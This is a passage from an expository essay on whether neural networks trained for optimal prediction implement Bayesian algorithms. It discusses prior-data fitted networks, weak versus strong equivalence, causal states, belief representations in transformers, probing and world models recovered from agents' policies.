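The discussion so far concerns outputs, but Ortega and colleagues also claim that a trained network's memory comes to track sufficient statistics. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) makes the same claim, describing an adaptive algorithm that runs in the network's activations and is based on sufficient statistics.

This claim assumes that information about earlier observations can reach later forecasts only through the network's state, a premise the derivation doesn't use. Recurrent networks satisfy it by design. If heads-heads and heads-tails left such a network in the same state, it would give the same forecast after a further tails, although the optimal forecasts are 3/5 and 2/5. An optimal network must therefore be in different states after the two histories. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has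 access to the whole sequence each time it makes a forecast. The sequence is then a sufficient statistic, which makes the claim almost trivial.

Even for a recurrent network, the argument shows only that the state retains enough information for optimal prediction, because the log loss does not penalize remembering more. To conclude that the state contains only the two counts, one would also have to assume that something, such as a tight limit on memory, discards any other information. Ortega and colleagues do not claim that the statistics are minimal.

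### Prior-data fitted networks

Müller and colleagues turned the theorem into a method for building *prior-data fitted networks*. A researcher writes a program that generates artificial datasets, and this program serves as the prior. The researcher then draws datasets from it, hides some of the labels in each, and trains a transformer to predict them from the rest of the data. Given a real dataset, the trained network makes its predictions in a single pass, with no further training. The method only requires sampling from the prior, whereas older approximations require formulas for its probabilities.

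Müller and colleagues first tested the method on Gaussian processes, a family of priors over functions for which the posterior predictive has an exact formula. On datasets of up to 2,000 examples, the network's predictions were very close to the exact ones, and they got closer as it trained on more artificial datasets. In one plot, the two sets of predictions are so similar that they marked the differences with red arrows.

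They then let the smoothness and scale of the functions vary as well, so there was no exact formula to compare the network with. By the same identity, the loss equals the distance from the posterior predictive plus a constant that is the same for every method, so the method with the lowest loss is the closest even though nobody can calculate the target. The network had a lower loss than two standard approximations. It also made its forecasts more than 200 times faster than one of them and at least 1,000 times faster than the other, not counting training time.

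The best-known descendants are the TabPFN models, which make predictions from tables of data. The first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and the second, from 2025, 10,000 rows and 500 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a model with 220 million parameters that handles a million rows and 6,000 columns. Its main test is TabArena, which *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes as a benchmark of 51 datasets with between 748 and 150,000 rows. By the developer's own figures, TabPFN-3.5 is 130 Elo points ahead of AutoGluon 1.6 extreme, an automated system that tunes and combines many models, and takes a fifth of the time. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 68 per cent of comparisons.

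Real tables don't come from the artificial prior, so a good score requires both a prior that resembles real data and a network that closely approximates its posterior predictive. These scores therefore don't measure the approximation by itself. An earlier model's bad scores could have come from a poor approximation or an unrealistic prior.

Performance on harder data suggests that the prior matters. On the BeyondArena benchmark, some test rows come from a group missing from the training rows, such as a new hospital, or from a later period. Prior Labs reports that tuned combinations of conventional neural networks still lead on grouped, temporal and large datasets, although TabPFN-3.5 matches the best rivals on grouped and temporal data when tables of more than 100,000 rows are excluded. For TabPFN-3.5, the company adjusted the artificial prior towards grouped and wide tables, among other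 things. It also doubled the network's width and changed how it encodes the data, so the overall gain over the previous version can't be credited to the prior alone.

### A comparison with the exact estimator

In *Universal priors*, Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested a transformer on a problem that is more complex than the coin problem but still has an exact answer in simple cases. An example is estimating the scoring rate of every player in a hockey league from one season's goal counts, without knowing how rates are distributed across the league. One player's count gives little information, but all the counts together give information about the league, which improves the estimate for each player. Statisticians call this *empirical Bayes*.

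During training, the program draws a distribution of rates, then rates from that distribution, then counts from those rates. It scores the network by its squared error on the rates. Much like the log loss, this loss splits into an unavoidable part and a part that depends on the network, here the average squared distance between its estimates and the posterior mean. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the posterior mean. This is the *hierarchical Bayes estimator*, which averages over both the possible distributions and the possible rates.

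To make that estimator easy to calculate, Cannella and colleagues restricted the league to 2, 5 or 10 candidate distributions. They trained each transformer for 200,000 steps of 200 sequences, or 40 million sequences in all. They then compared the transformer's distance from the exact estimator with that estimator's *regret*, its extra squared error relative to someone who knows the true distribution. The distance was very small by comparison. However, for each number of candidates, they had drawn 2,000 sets and kept the one with the highest regret, so that the regret would be much larger than the distance. The result supports approximate Bayesian estimation, but this selection makes the distances look smaller, and they are plotted without stated values.

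On sequences longer than those it was trained on, the transformer departs from Bayes' rule in a predictable way. This type of transformer has no information about position and combines its inputs by weighted averages, so in theory its output depends on the proportions of different counts and not on how many counts there are. When it is trained on sequences of length *n* and tested on a longer length *m*, it should therefore underweight the evidence, raising the likelihood to the power n/m before multiplying it by the prior. A coin forecaster trained on ten tosses that did the same would treat 30 heads in 40 tosses as 7.5 heads in 10, and would put the probability of heads at 8.5/12, about 0.71, instead of 31/42, about 0.74. Cannella and colleagues compared the transformer's outputs with estimators that used various powers, and the best match used a power close to n/m.

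The test distribution need not always match the training distribution. An ideal forecaster trained on the uniform supply gives heads a probability of 10/12 after nine heads in ten tosses, and 91/102 after 90 heads in 100, so its forecast for a coin of bias 0.9 approaches 0.9. If the supply had contained no coin above 0.8, its forecast could never exceed 0.8. Cannella and colleagues prove a similar result for empirical Bayes. If the training prior puts enough probability near every possible distribution of rates, the regret of the exact estimator shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows, whatever the true distribution. Such priors, which they call *universal*, can be simple.

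Experiments are consistent with the theorem. Teh, Jabbour and Polyanskiy (2025), in *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers*, had already found that transformers with about 100,000 parameters beat the best classical estimator on unfamiliar artificial data and on real data from hockey, baseball and books. Cannella and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of 512 counts using their simple prior, then tested it on two other families of distributions, averaging over 4,096 runs. It beat the same classical estimator on both. However, the theorem applies to the exact estimator, and its guarantee extends to a transformer only if the transformer approximates that estimator closely enough. Cannella and colleagues prove that a learner that perfectly minimises its training loss does so if the number of training sequences grows faster than any power of their length, but they do not prove that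 ordinary training finds that minimum.

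## Why the same behaviour leaves the algorithm open

Suppose training succeeds completely, and a network gives the forecast (h+1)/(n+2) after every possible history of up to 19 tosses. Even then, the forecasts alone would not show how the network arrives at them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Comparing outputs tests which function a system computes, and only on the histories compared.
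2. Many different algorithms can compute any such function.
3. Training scores a network by its outputs. Among algorithms with the same outputs, it can favour one only because that one is easier to learn or because the network lacks the capacity for the others.
4. So a match in outputs does not identify the algorithm.

The first two premises are enough to show that the outputs do not determine the algorithm. The third answers the possible objection that training a network towards optimal forecasts must also train it to compute them as the Bayesian formula does.

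### Three algorithms for the same forecasts

In an episode of 20 forecasts, the first comes before any toss and the last comes after 19 tosses. At least three quite different algorithms get all 20 forecasts right.

The *counter* is the Bayesian state machine introduced earlier, with the counts (n, h) as its state. After n tosses, h can be anything from 0 to n, so there are n+1 possible states. Over the whole episode, the counter needs 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 states.

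The *table* stores a forecast for every possible history, computed in advance. The machine looks up the entry for the tosses so far and does no arithmetic. There are 2^n histories of n tosses, so the table has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^19 = 1,048,575 entries. They can be arranged as a tree, in which each toss leads from the current entry to one of two entries below it. Merging all entries with the same counts would turn this tree into the counter's 210 states.

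The *error-corrector* keeps its last forecast, p, and the number of tosses, n. It starts with p = 1/2. When a toss comes in, with x = 1 for heads and x = 0 for tails, it moves its forecast part of the way towards the result:

new p = p + (x − p)/(n + 3).

For heads-tails-heads this gives the familiar forecasts 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5. To check that this always works, suppose the forecast so far is right, so that p = (h+1)/(n+2). Then

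p + (x − p)/(n + 3) = [(n + 2)p + x]/(n + 3) = (h + 1 + x)/(n + 3).

There are now h + x heads in n + 1 tosses, so the last expression is the coin formula for the longer history. Since the first forecast is right, all the later ones are too.

The error-corrector does not resemble Bayes' rule, since it has no θ, prior or likelihood and never represents a distribution over biases. The counter is a borderline case, because its two numbers determine the posterior, Beta(h+1, n−h+1), and could be read as shorthand for it. An observer could also calculate the posterior from the error-corrector's two numbers, since h = p(n+2) − 1, but the procedure itself never does this.

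The error-corrector has to keep n. Its forecast is 1/2 both before any toss and after one head and one tail, but a head on the next toss should raise it to 2/3 in the first case and to 3/5 in the second. It therefore has 210 states as well.

The coin example is stricter than some of the usual illustrations, because no set of histories within the 20 forecasts can separate its three algorithms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of choosing the option with the highest expected value. A person might calculate the expected values, pick the option that pays best in the most likely outcome, or imagine a few outcomes and average them. The second and third methods only approximate the first. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.6, one option pays 10 in rain and nothing otherwise, and another pays 9 in rain and 5 otherwise. The most-likely-outcome rule picks the first option,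 although its expected value is 6 and the other's is 7.4. Enough choices of this kind would tell the methods apart.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists call two systems *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also run the same algorithm. *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of Zenon Pylyshyn's book *Computation and Cognition* (1984), ties strong equivalence to a system's *functional architecture*, the basic operations that make up its algorithms.

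One of Pylyshyn's examples is hashing, which looks up an entry by calculating its address from its name. On a computer that can go straight to any address, this takes about the same number of steps however many entries there are. Turing's original machine keeps its symbols in a line on a tape, and if it imitates hashing, the number of steps grows as the square of the number of entries. The two machines return the same entries, but the number of steps depends on table size in such different ways that Pylyshyn would not call them strongly equivalent.

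The distinction shows that "same outputs" and "same algorithm" are separate claims, but Pylyshyn argued that the second can still be tested. He was answering John R. Anderson, among others. In 1978, before developing rational analysis, Anderson had claimed that behavioural data cannot be used to choose between models that predict the same behaviour. Pylyshyn replied that finite observations never single out one theory in any science. Someone could even defend a flat earth by inventing suitable laws of physics, but scientists look for the theory with the most general laws and the fewest adjustable parts. He added that psychologists can observe more than people's answers, for example by timing the answers or asking people to think aloud.

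In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller describes a case in which response times helped distinguish two algorithms that give the same answers. In an experiment that Sternberg published in 1966, people saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and had to say whether it had been on the list. A search that stops when it finds the digit gives the same answers as one that always continues to the end. Stopping early should be faster when the digit is near the start, but response times depended on the length of the list and not on the digit's position. People apparently searched the whole list every time. Buller concludes that the simplest or most efficient algorithm is not always the right guess.

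Buller is also more sceptical than Pylyshyn about timing evidence. He argues that timing can distinguish between algorithms only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. If the same step could run on a fast circuit in one trial and a slow one in the next, the time taken would be a poor guide to the number of steps.

This kind of evidence is little help with the coin network. A recurrent network performs the same multiplications and additions at every toss, whatever the history, so its speed doesn't reveal its algorithm. Timing wouldn't distinguish the counter from the error-corrector either. Pylyshyn's test for *complexity equivalence* compares how the use of time, memory or other resources varies with the input, and treats any fixed series of steps as one step. The counter and the error-corrector each do a fixed amount of arithmetic per toss, so they are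 equivalent by this test. The table is not equivalent to them, because of the storage it needs. Pylyshyn considered the test necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

Mistakes are another source of evidence about the algorithm. Pylyshyn cites models of children's subtraction that explain seemingly random slips by many detailed rules and sub-steps. A network that matches the optimal forecasts exactly makes no mistakes to analyse, so its algorithm is harder to identify than that of a network that makes errors.

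The meaning of "strong equivalence" has started to shift. Richardson and colleagues call Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence" and think it is too demanding for comparing brains with computers. They use "strong equivalence" for a match on seven observable features of a process, such as trial and revision. Two systems can share these features while running different algorithms. Here, "strong equivalence" has Pylyshyn's meaning.

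### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version of the table, a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every string of sentences that people could type in that time and in which one side's contributions are sensible. They might have done this by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the tester types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the tester's next sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and continues in the same way. Block also described a version arranged as a tree, which is the same design as the coin table.

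Block's machine would have a sensible reply to anything, but he judged that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every clever remark in advance. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, which a single counterexample can refute. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. That processing need not be like a human's. Block was happy to call Martians with quite different internal mechanisms intelligent, so long as those mechanisms did not rule intelligence out, as looking up ready-made replies does.

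Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Whoever is right about this, behaviour still underdetermines the algorithm, because the coin table and the counter give the same outputs by different procedures whether or not either counts as intelligent.

Block's example does not show that any existing system works by looking things up. He considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words. If an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. This is fair in a dispute about the meaning of "intelligence", but someone who wants to know how a particular trained network works can reasonably ignore machines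 that nobody could build.

### How well the premises hold up

The size of tables is therefore the obvious objection to the second premise. The coin table for 20 forecasts is small for a computer, since a million entries of four bytes each take up about four megabytes. But it is too large for the coin network of Ortega and colleagues, because a standard layer of 20 LSTM cells has fewer than 2,000 weights and cannot store a million independent entries. However, they trained the network on episodes of only ten tosses, for which a table needs 1,023 entries, so the number of weights does not rule out a table for those episodes. A better argument against a table there is that each rare history has so few training examples.

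A network could also keep the whole history without storing a table. Distinguishing 1,048,575 histories takes 20 bits of memory, compared with 8 for the counter's 210 states, and 20 bits fit in a single 32-bit number. The network could then calculate each forecast from the full list of tosses.

Even if limited capacity rules out the table, it still allows the counter, the error-corrector and variants such as keeping separate counts of heads and tails. The objection also relies on the number of weights, which is a fact about the network's internals rather than its behaviour. Block made a similar point about a proposal to define intelligence as responding sensibly without exponential growth in computation. He argued that anyone who adds that condition has accepted that internal processing matters.

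The third premise has a formal basis. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri et al., 2026) proves that all weight settings with the same behaviour have the same loss, on the training sample and on average over the distribution it came from. This follows because the loss depends on a network's weights only through its outputs. One of the paper's examples reorders a network's hidden units and moves their connections with them. Twenty cells that all have different weights can be reordered in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways without changing any output. These arrangements all run the same algorithm with its parts in different places, so the example by itself shows only that the implementation is open. But the theorem also gives the same loss to a setting that implements the counter and one that implements the error-corrector, provided the network can implement both.

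The usual objection is that training involves more than the loss. It starts from particular random weights, changes them in small steps, and often adds a penalty for large weights, which depends on more than the outputs. Any of these might make one algorithm far more likely than another, and the third premise allows for this by including ease of learning. It isn't obvious which of the coin algorithms training would favour, since both the counter and the error-corrector need a division, which a network of weighted sums and squashing functions can only approximate. If researchers established such a preference, it would be good evidence about the algorithm. But that evidence would come from studying training, because forecasts can't distinguish two algorithms that forecast identically.

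Against the first premise, one can object that a test could cover every possible input instead of a sample. This would be stronger evidence, as an example that Buller takes from the philosopher Owen Flanagan shows. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, so it seems to return whatever number it receives. For the input 6 it returns 126. Its rule turns out to be

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n,

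where the product is zero for the first five inputs. The sixth input excludes the simple hypothesis. But suppose the program ends with + (2n − n) instead of + n. It then goes through different intermediate steps and gives the same output for every input, so no amount of further testing can reveal the difference.

The same happens with the coin. Gauss's method for calculating integrals gives eleven biases between 0 and 1, each with a weight, whose weighted sum equals the integral for every polynomial of degree up to 21. The integrals in the coin formula involve polynomials of degree n and n+1. A forecaster that applies Bayes' rule to only these eleven biases, with the weights as its prior, therefore gives exactly (h+1)/(n+2) after any history of up to 20 tosses. After that its forecasts differ from the formula, and in a long run of heads they level off near 0.989, the highest of the eleven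 biases. Testing longer histories would distinguish this forecaster from the formula, as it would the table, which has no entries after 19 tosses. It would not distinguish the counter from the error-corrector, because they agree on histories of every length.

How much a match is worth follows from Bayes' rule itself. For two algorithms A and B,

P(A | match)/P(B | match) = [P(match | A)/P(match | B)] × [P(A)/P(B)].

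If both algorithms were certain to produce the observed forecasts, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds between them do not change. If one of them could not have produced those forecasts, it is ruled out. A close match over 20 forecasts excludes many algorithms, including any that reports the raw frequency of heads, uses only the latest toss or assumes that all coins are fair. If a recurrent network matches exactly, its state must also preserve the two counts in some form. A match is therefore substantial evidence about the algorithm, but it provides no evidence for choosing among algorithms that all give the same forecasts. Whether trained networks that behave alike differ internally has to be measured.

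### When are two algorithms the same?

All of this assumes that people can tell one algorithm from another, which is hard. In *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, Sohail and Ali (2025) compare four definitions of sameness for computer programs. The weakest is functional equivalence, which is the same as weak equivalence. In one of their examples, a program searches through pairs of whole numbers n and x for cases where 2^n − 7 = x², and returns the largest x that it finds. A program that simply returns 181 is functionally equivalent, because 181 is the answer to the search, but hardly anyone would say that the two programs use the same algorithm. Functional equivalence can also be hard to establish. A tester can check a finite set of inputs one by one, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs with infinitely many inputs are functionally equivalent.

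The strictest definition requires the two programs to have exactly the same text, so renaming a variable creates a new algorithm. Of the two definitions in between, one compares the instructions a compiler produces from each program, and the other compares the programs' grammatical structure. Both ignore variable names but can be sensitive to trivial changes, such as the order in which a program adds two numbers.

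The coin algorithms show why it is hard to draw a sharp boundary between one algorithm and another. The error-corrector's rule, p + (x − p)/(n + 3), can also be written as [(n + 2)p + x]/(n + 3). A programmer might then store the product (n + 2)p instead of p. This product starts at 1 and each toss adds x to it, so it always equals h + 1, and the procedure has become the counter. Programmers often make changes like these without thinking that they have invented a new algorithm, but the original procedure adjusts a forecast and the final one counts heads.

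Sohail and Ali avoid the boundary problem by measuring similarity in degrees. Their measure combines four features: whether two programs' outputs agree, how their memory use grows with the size of the input, how their running time grows, and which basic operations they use. They tested it on 350 Python programs for sorting lists, searching lists and recognising prime numbers. When they grouped the sorting programs by these features, the groups matched the developers' types 79.1 per cent of the time. The measure is useful for finding near-copies of a program, but the developers' labels already depend on a prior decision about what counts as the same type. For the coin, the measure would separate the table from the other two by its storage, and the error-corrector from the counter by its extra subtraction. It would also separate the error-corrector from its rearranged version, which uses a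 multiplication.

Sohail and Ali point out that results may depend on numerical precision, so the same algorithm can give different outputs. Suppose the error-corrector rounds its forecast to two decimal places after every toss. In a run of heads, it reaches 0.93 after the twelfth and stays there, because rounding removes every later correction. A counter that stores whole numbers and rounds only the forecast it reports gives 0.95 after 19 heads. The two algorithms are weakly equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a machine that rounds in this way.

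Any definition also needs a level of description. Sohail and Ali observe that subtraction and division reduce to the same operations on a Turing machine, while a strategy such as backtracking appears only in a more abstract description. For Pylyshyn, the functional architecture sets the level, because a step counts as basic only if the architecture can perform it directly. A neural network can directly compute only weighted sums and squashing functions. At that level, it at best imitates the counter or the error-corrector, without running either.

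Buller calls two procedures strongly equivalent when each state that one passes through corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and the transitions correspond too. Between tosses, the counter and the error-corrector match in this way, because the counter's h and n determine the error-corrector's p and n, and vice versa. Only the table differs from them. While processing a toss, however, the error-corrector computes the difference x − p, and the counter has no corresponding state. The three procedures therefore count as two algorithms if one compares only their memories between tosses, and as three if one also compares the arithmetic steps within each toss.

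## What optimal behaviour does require of the internal states

Optimal forecasts don't determine which algorithm a recurrent network uses, but they do constrain its memory. If two histories call for different forecasts, either now or after some further observations, the network must be in a different state after each history.

### The proof

Suppose that an agent computes each forecast from its current state, as an LSTM network does, and that its forecasts are optimal after every history.

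1. Suppose that two histories, *u* and *v*, leave the agent in the same state.
2. From that state, a further heads leads to a single new state. The agent is therefore in the same state after *u* and heads as after *v* and heads, and likewise for any longer continuation.
3. So the agent gives the same forecasts after *u* as after *v*, both immediately and after every continuation.
4. All these forecasts are optimal, so the optimal forecasts after *u* and *v* agree too.
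5. The probability of a whole future sequence is the product of the forecasts along it. Every possible future is therefore equally probable after *u* and after *v*, which means that the two histories share the same minimal sufficient statistic.

Each state of the agent therefore corresponds to exactly one value of the minimal statistic. Several states may share the same value, because two histories with identical futures may still leave the agent in different states.

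For the coin, the minimal statistic is the pair (*n*, *h*). The current forecast alone is not enough, as the error-corrector showed. It is 1/2 both before any toss and after one head and one tail, but a head on the next toss should raise it by different amounts in the two cases. Many pairs share a forecast in this way, and the 210 pairs in an episode of 20 forecasts give only 139 different forecasts. The current forecast *p* and the forecast after one more head together identify the pair. The head raises the forecast by (1 − *p*)/(*n* + 3), so *p* and the size of the rise give *n*, and *p* and *n* then give *h*.

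The agent may also remember things it doesn't need. After 19 tosses of a coin from the uniform supply, all 20 values of *h* are equally likely, so *h* carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of information. The full list of tosses carries about 15.3 bits on average. The other 11 bits come from the order of the heads and tails, which makes no difference to any optimal forecast.

### From automata to causal states

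Computer scientists have known a version of this result since the 1950s as the Myhill–Nerode theorem. It concerns machines that read a string of symbols and either accept or reject it. Two strings are equivalent if adding the same symbols to both always leads a correct machine to accept both or reject both. The smallest correct machine has one state for each class of equivalent strings, and it is unique except for the names of its states.

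For example, a machine that recognises binary numbers divisible by three needs three states, one for each remainder. A machine that keeps the remainder after division by six also gives the right answers. Each of its six states corresponds to one of the three remainders after division by three.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, developed the corresponding theory for random sequences. They define a *causal state* as the set of all histories that give the same probabilities to every possible future. "Causal" here means only that one kind of event follows another with a definite probability, and it refers to the process that produces the data, not to the inner workings of anything that predicts it. One can find the causal states by grouping histories by the probabilities they give for the next observation, splitting the groups by the probabilities for the next two,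 and continuing until no group splits further. For the coin, two rounds are enough.

Their refinement lemma covers any summary of the history that predicts as well as the full history. Each value of such a summary must fall within a single causal state, apart from histories whose total probability is zero. The proof uses entropy. If one value covered two causal states, its forecast would have to blend two different distributions, and a blend is more uncertain than its parts are on average. Unlike the proof above, this one doesn't follow the agent from state to state, so the lemma applies even to summaries that can't be updated one observation at a time.

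Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that the causal states have the lowest entropy of any summary that predicts equally well, and that any such summary with the same entropy is the same set of states with different labels, again ignoring histories of probability zero.

Their main theorems assume infinitely long histories. An endless record of tosses would reveal a coin's bias exactly, so in that setting the coin has one causal state for each value of θ. They call the pairs (*n*, *h*) transient causal states, which describe how a growing record narrows down the possibilities. The step-by-step proof above applies directly to finite histories.

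### Where the requirement weakens

The proof assumes exact optimality on every history, and no trained network has been shown to meet that standard. If every forecast is instead within ε of the optimal one, two histories can share a state only if their optimal forecasts, now and after every shared continuation, are within 2ε of each other. With ε = 0.01, the agent must still distinguish the empty history from heads-tails, because the optimal forecasts after one more head are 0.667 and 0.6. But it could treat 8 heads in 16 tosses and 9 heads in 18 as the same. The optimal forecast is 1/2 for both, and after one more head the optimal forecasts are 0.526 and 0.524. A network that is close to optimal only on average can also merge rare histories that have very different futures, with almost no effect on its average performance.

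A limited horizon also relaxes the requirement. As Shalizi and Crutchfield point out, an agent that needs to predict only the next *L* observations can merge histories that give the same predictions for those observations, even if their later predictions differ. In an episode of 20 forecasts, only one forecast remains after 19 tosses. If six of those tosses were heads, that forecast is 7/21, or 1/3. The agent can reuse its state from after a single tails, which also calls for 1/3, because no further forecasts follow. Eight of the 20 final pairs of head and tail counts allow this kind of reuse, so an exactly optimal machine needs 202 states instead of 210.

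Histories of probability zero, such as heads then tails when every coin is two-headed or two-tailed, put no constraint on the states. An optimal agent must still meet the requirement for possible histories that are missing from a test, but the test gives no direct evidence that the agent is optimal on those histories.

Tasks that call for actions can require much less memory, because different beliefs may lead to the same choice. An agent that only has to guess which side will come up next does best by choosing the side that has come up more often, so it needs to remember the lead of heads over tails but not the number of tosses. Over 19 tosses the lead has 39 possible values, compared with 210 pairs of head and tail counts. A forecaster scored by absolute error also needs to know only the likelier side. Shalizi and Crutchfield accept that it is easy to invent tasks for which the best rule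 of behaviour doesn't use the causal states. Optimal play in such a task is weak evidence that an agent holds a full belief state.

### Beliefs inside transformers

For the coin, the counts and the posterior, or belief state, determine each other. An exactly optimal recurrent forecaster must therefore carry the information in the posterior, at least until the last toss. Ku and colleagues note a similar connection in language models, where predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) requires a sufficient statistic of the earlier ones, and a Bayesian posterior can serve as that statistic for some datasets.

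Most of the recent evidence comes from transformers, where optimality requires less of the internal states. A transformer can reread the whole sequence for every forecast, so its last layer only has to supply the next forecast at each position. If researchers find a fuller belief there, they have learned something about the network that its optimal forecasts don't imply.

A belief over three hidden possibilities can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one possibility. Researchers can check whether a simple mapping takes a network's activations to the right points. Shai and colleagues (2024) traced the geometry of beliefs in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Levinson (2026) continued this work, and Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) argued that transformers carry out a constrained form of step-by-step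 belief updating. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, credit these studies but point out that they examined cases included in training and did not always check whether changing a belief representation changed the forecasts.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained small transformers on groups of three symbols. One symbol, the parent, is positive or negative with equal probability. Each of the other two, the children, independently has the parent's value with probability *p*. The training program shuffles the three symbols, so the network often receives a child first and has to infer the parent's value. When *p* is 0.8, one positive child makes the odds of a positive parent 4 to 1, and two make them 16 to 1. If one child is positive and the other negative, the odds are even.

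The odds are also even before any symbol appears, which creates the same ambiguity as the coin forecast of 1/2. After two children the next symbol must be the parent, but at the start of a group it could be any of the three. An optimal predictor must therefore track which symbols have appeared as well as the odds.

The 45 trained networks, each with 4,051 parameters, represented both the evidence about the parent and how many of the symbols had appeared. The evidence lay along one direction in the activations after the attention step, which combines information from different positions. The final normalisation step, which rescales the activations, reflected the count.

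The experiment used three sets of symbols, with *p* equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For one set in each network, the training loss excluded predictions of a parent that followed both its children. The KL divergence from the exact Bayesian answer was about ten times larger for these withheld predictions than for the networks' predictions overall, but the withheld predictions were still far better than a random baseline. Optimality on the training cases doesn't imply this generalization, so Mohammadpour and Franke attribute it to the similar ways in which the networks represent the three sets. They also report that editing the internal representations changed the predictions in line with Bayes' rule.

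### Decodable and used information

This last result matters because a network can contain information without using it. Researchers often look for information by training a *probe*, a second model that predicts some quantity, such as the number of heads, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the quantity is decodable.

Suppose a coin network has an extra unit that stores the first toss but does not affect the rest of the network. A probe could read the first toss perfectly from this unit, but deleting the unit would not change any forecast.

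The refinement proof shows that every exactly optimal recurrent forecaster for the coin has a function from its states to the counts, whichever algorithm it uses, setting aside the final merged states. A sufficiently flexible probe can learn that function. If the network stores the whole list of tosses, for example, the probe can count the heads itself. Its success only confirms what already followed from the optimal forecasts, so it doesn't help identify the algorithm. A probe limited to weighted sums of activations is more informative because it tests whether the counts are stored in a simple format, but even a simple format doesn't prove that the network uses them.

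Mikulik and colleagues looked for mappings between the states of recurrent networks and those of Bayes-optimal agents, and found that the states often matched no better after training than before it. They suspect a *reservoir effect*, in which a recurrent network with random weights mixes its inputs into its state but preserves much of the history, so a fitted mapping can extract it. An untrained network doesn't forecast well, so its outputs make poor use of whatever information its state preserves.

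A researcher can test directly whether the network uses what the probe reads by editing the network's state. After a head and then a tail, for example, the researcher could edit the state so that the probe reads two heads in two tosses instead of one. If the network uses this information, its forecast should rise from 1/2 to 3/4, and its later forecasts should follow from the new counts. If nothing changes, the probe has probably found information that the network doesn't use. A failed edit is harder to interpret if it creates a state that no real history produces, because the network may respond to such a state in unusual ways.

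### Recovering a model from a policy

The refinement proof is about what an agent must remember of its history. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied what an agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned about its environment. "World model" can refer to many things, from video generators to learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it to mean an estimate of the *transition probabilities*, the chance P that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

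Their environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from one another, and fixed transition probabilities. A goal of depth *n* is a sequence of *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Its policy, the rule that gives an action for each history and goal, then determines an estimate of every transition probability with an error of at most

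√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.7, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. It shrinks as the agent masters deeper goals.

The proof gives a procedure for finding the estimate. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. A researcher asks it to commit to making the door open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times in its next 100 pushes. An optimal robot chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is small and switches to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches 70, the median number of openings. By varying *r* and watching for the switch, the researcher can estimate the door's probability of opening to within about 0.01. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less precise.

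Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Like a player in the coin-guessing game, such an agent needs to know which action is best but not the probabilities themselves. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can use its optimal policy to narrow down the transition probabilities. The theorem also doesn't cover environments with hidden facts, such as the bias of a coin, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends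 it to these environments and to less general agents.

A recoverable model shows that the agent's mechanism must include information about the environment for the agent to be this competent. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, meaning one that avoids learning how the environment behaves. They add that the information must be present in a network's activations, since these determine its actions. But the procedure for recovering the model combines the agent's responses to many different goals, so the activations during any one task need not contain the whole model. Much of it could be spread across the weights.

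The theorem holds for any architecture, so it can't be used to distinguish one mechanism from another. It applies even to a table that lists an action for every history and goal. The procedure would recover the door's 0.7 from such a table, although no entry contains that number and looking up an action involves no planning. Richens and colleagues say that they prove that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

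They see some advantages over probing. Their procedure doesn't need access to the activations, and because it involves no trained probe, it can't mistake knowledge in the probe for knowledge in the agent. But probing may find knowledge in an agent that plans too badly to act on it. They also warn that intervention tests risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to a changed model amounts to assuming that it has a model. This would be a serious problem for a proof that assumed such responses, but less serious for an experiment that measures them.

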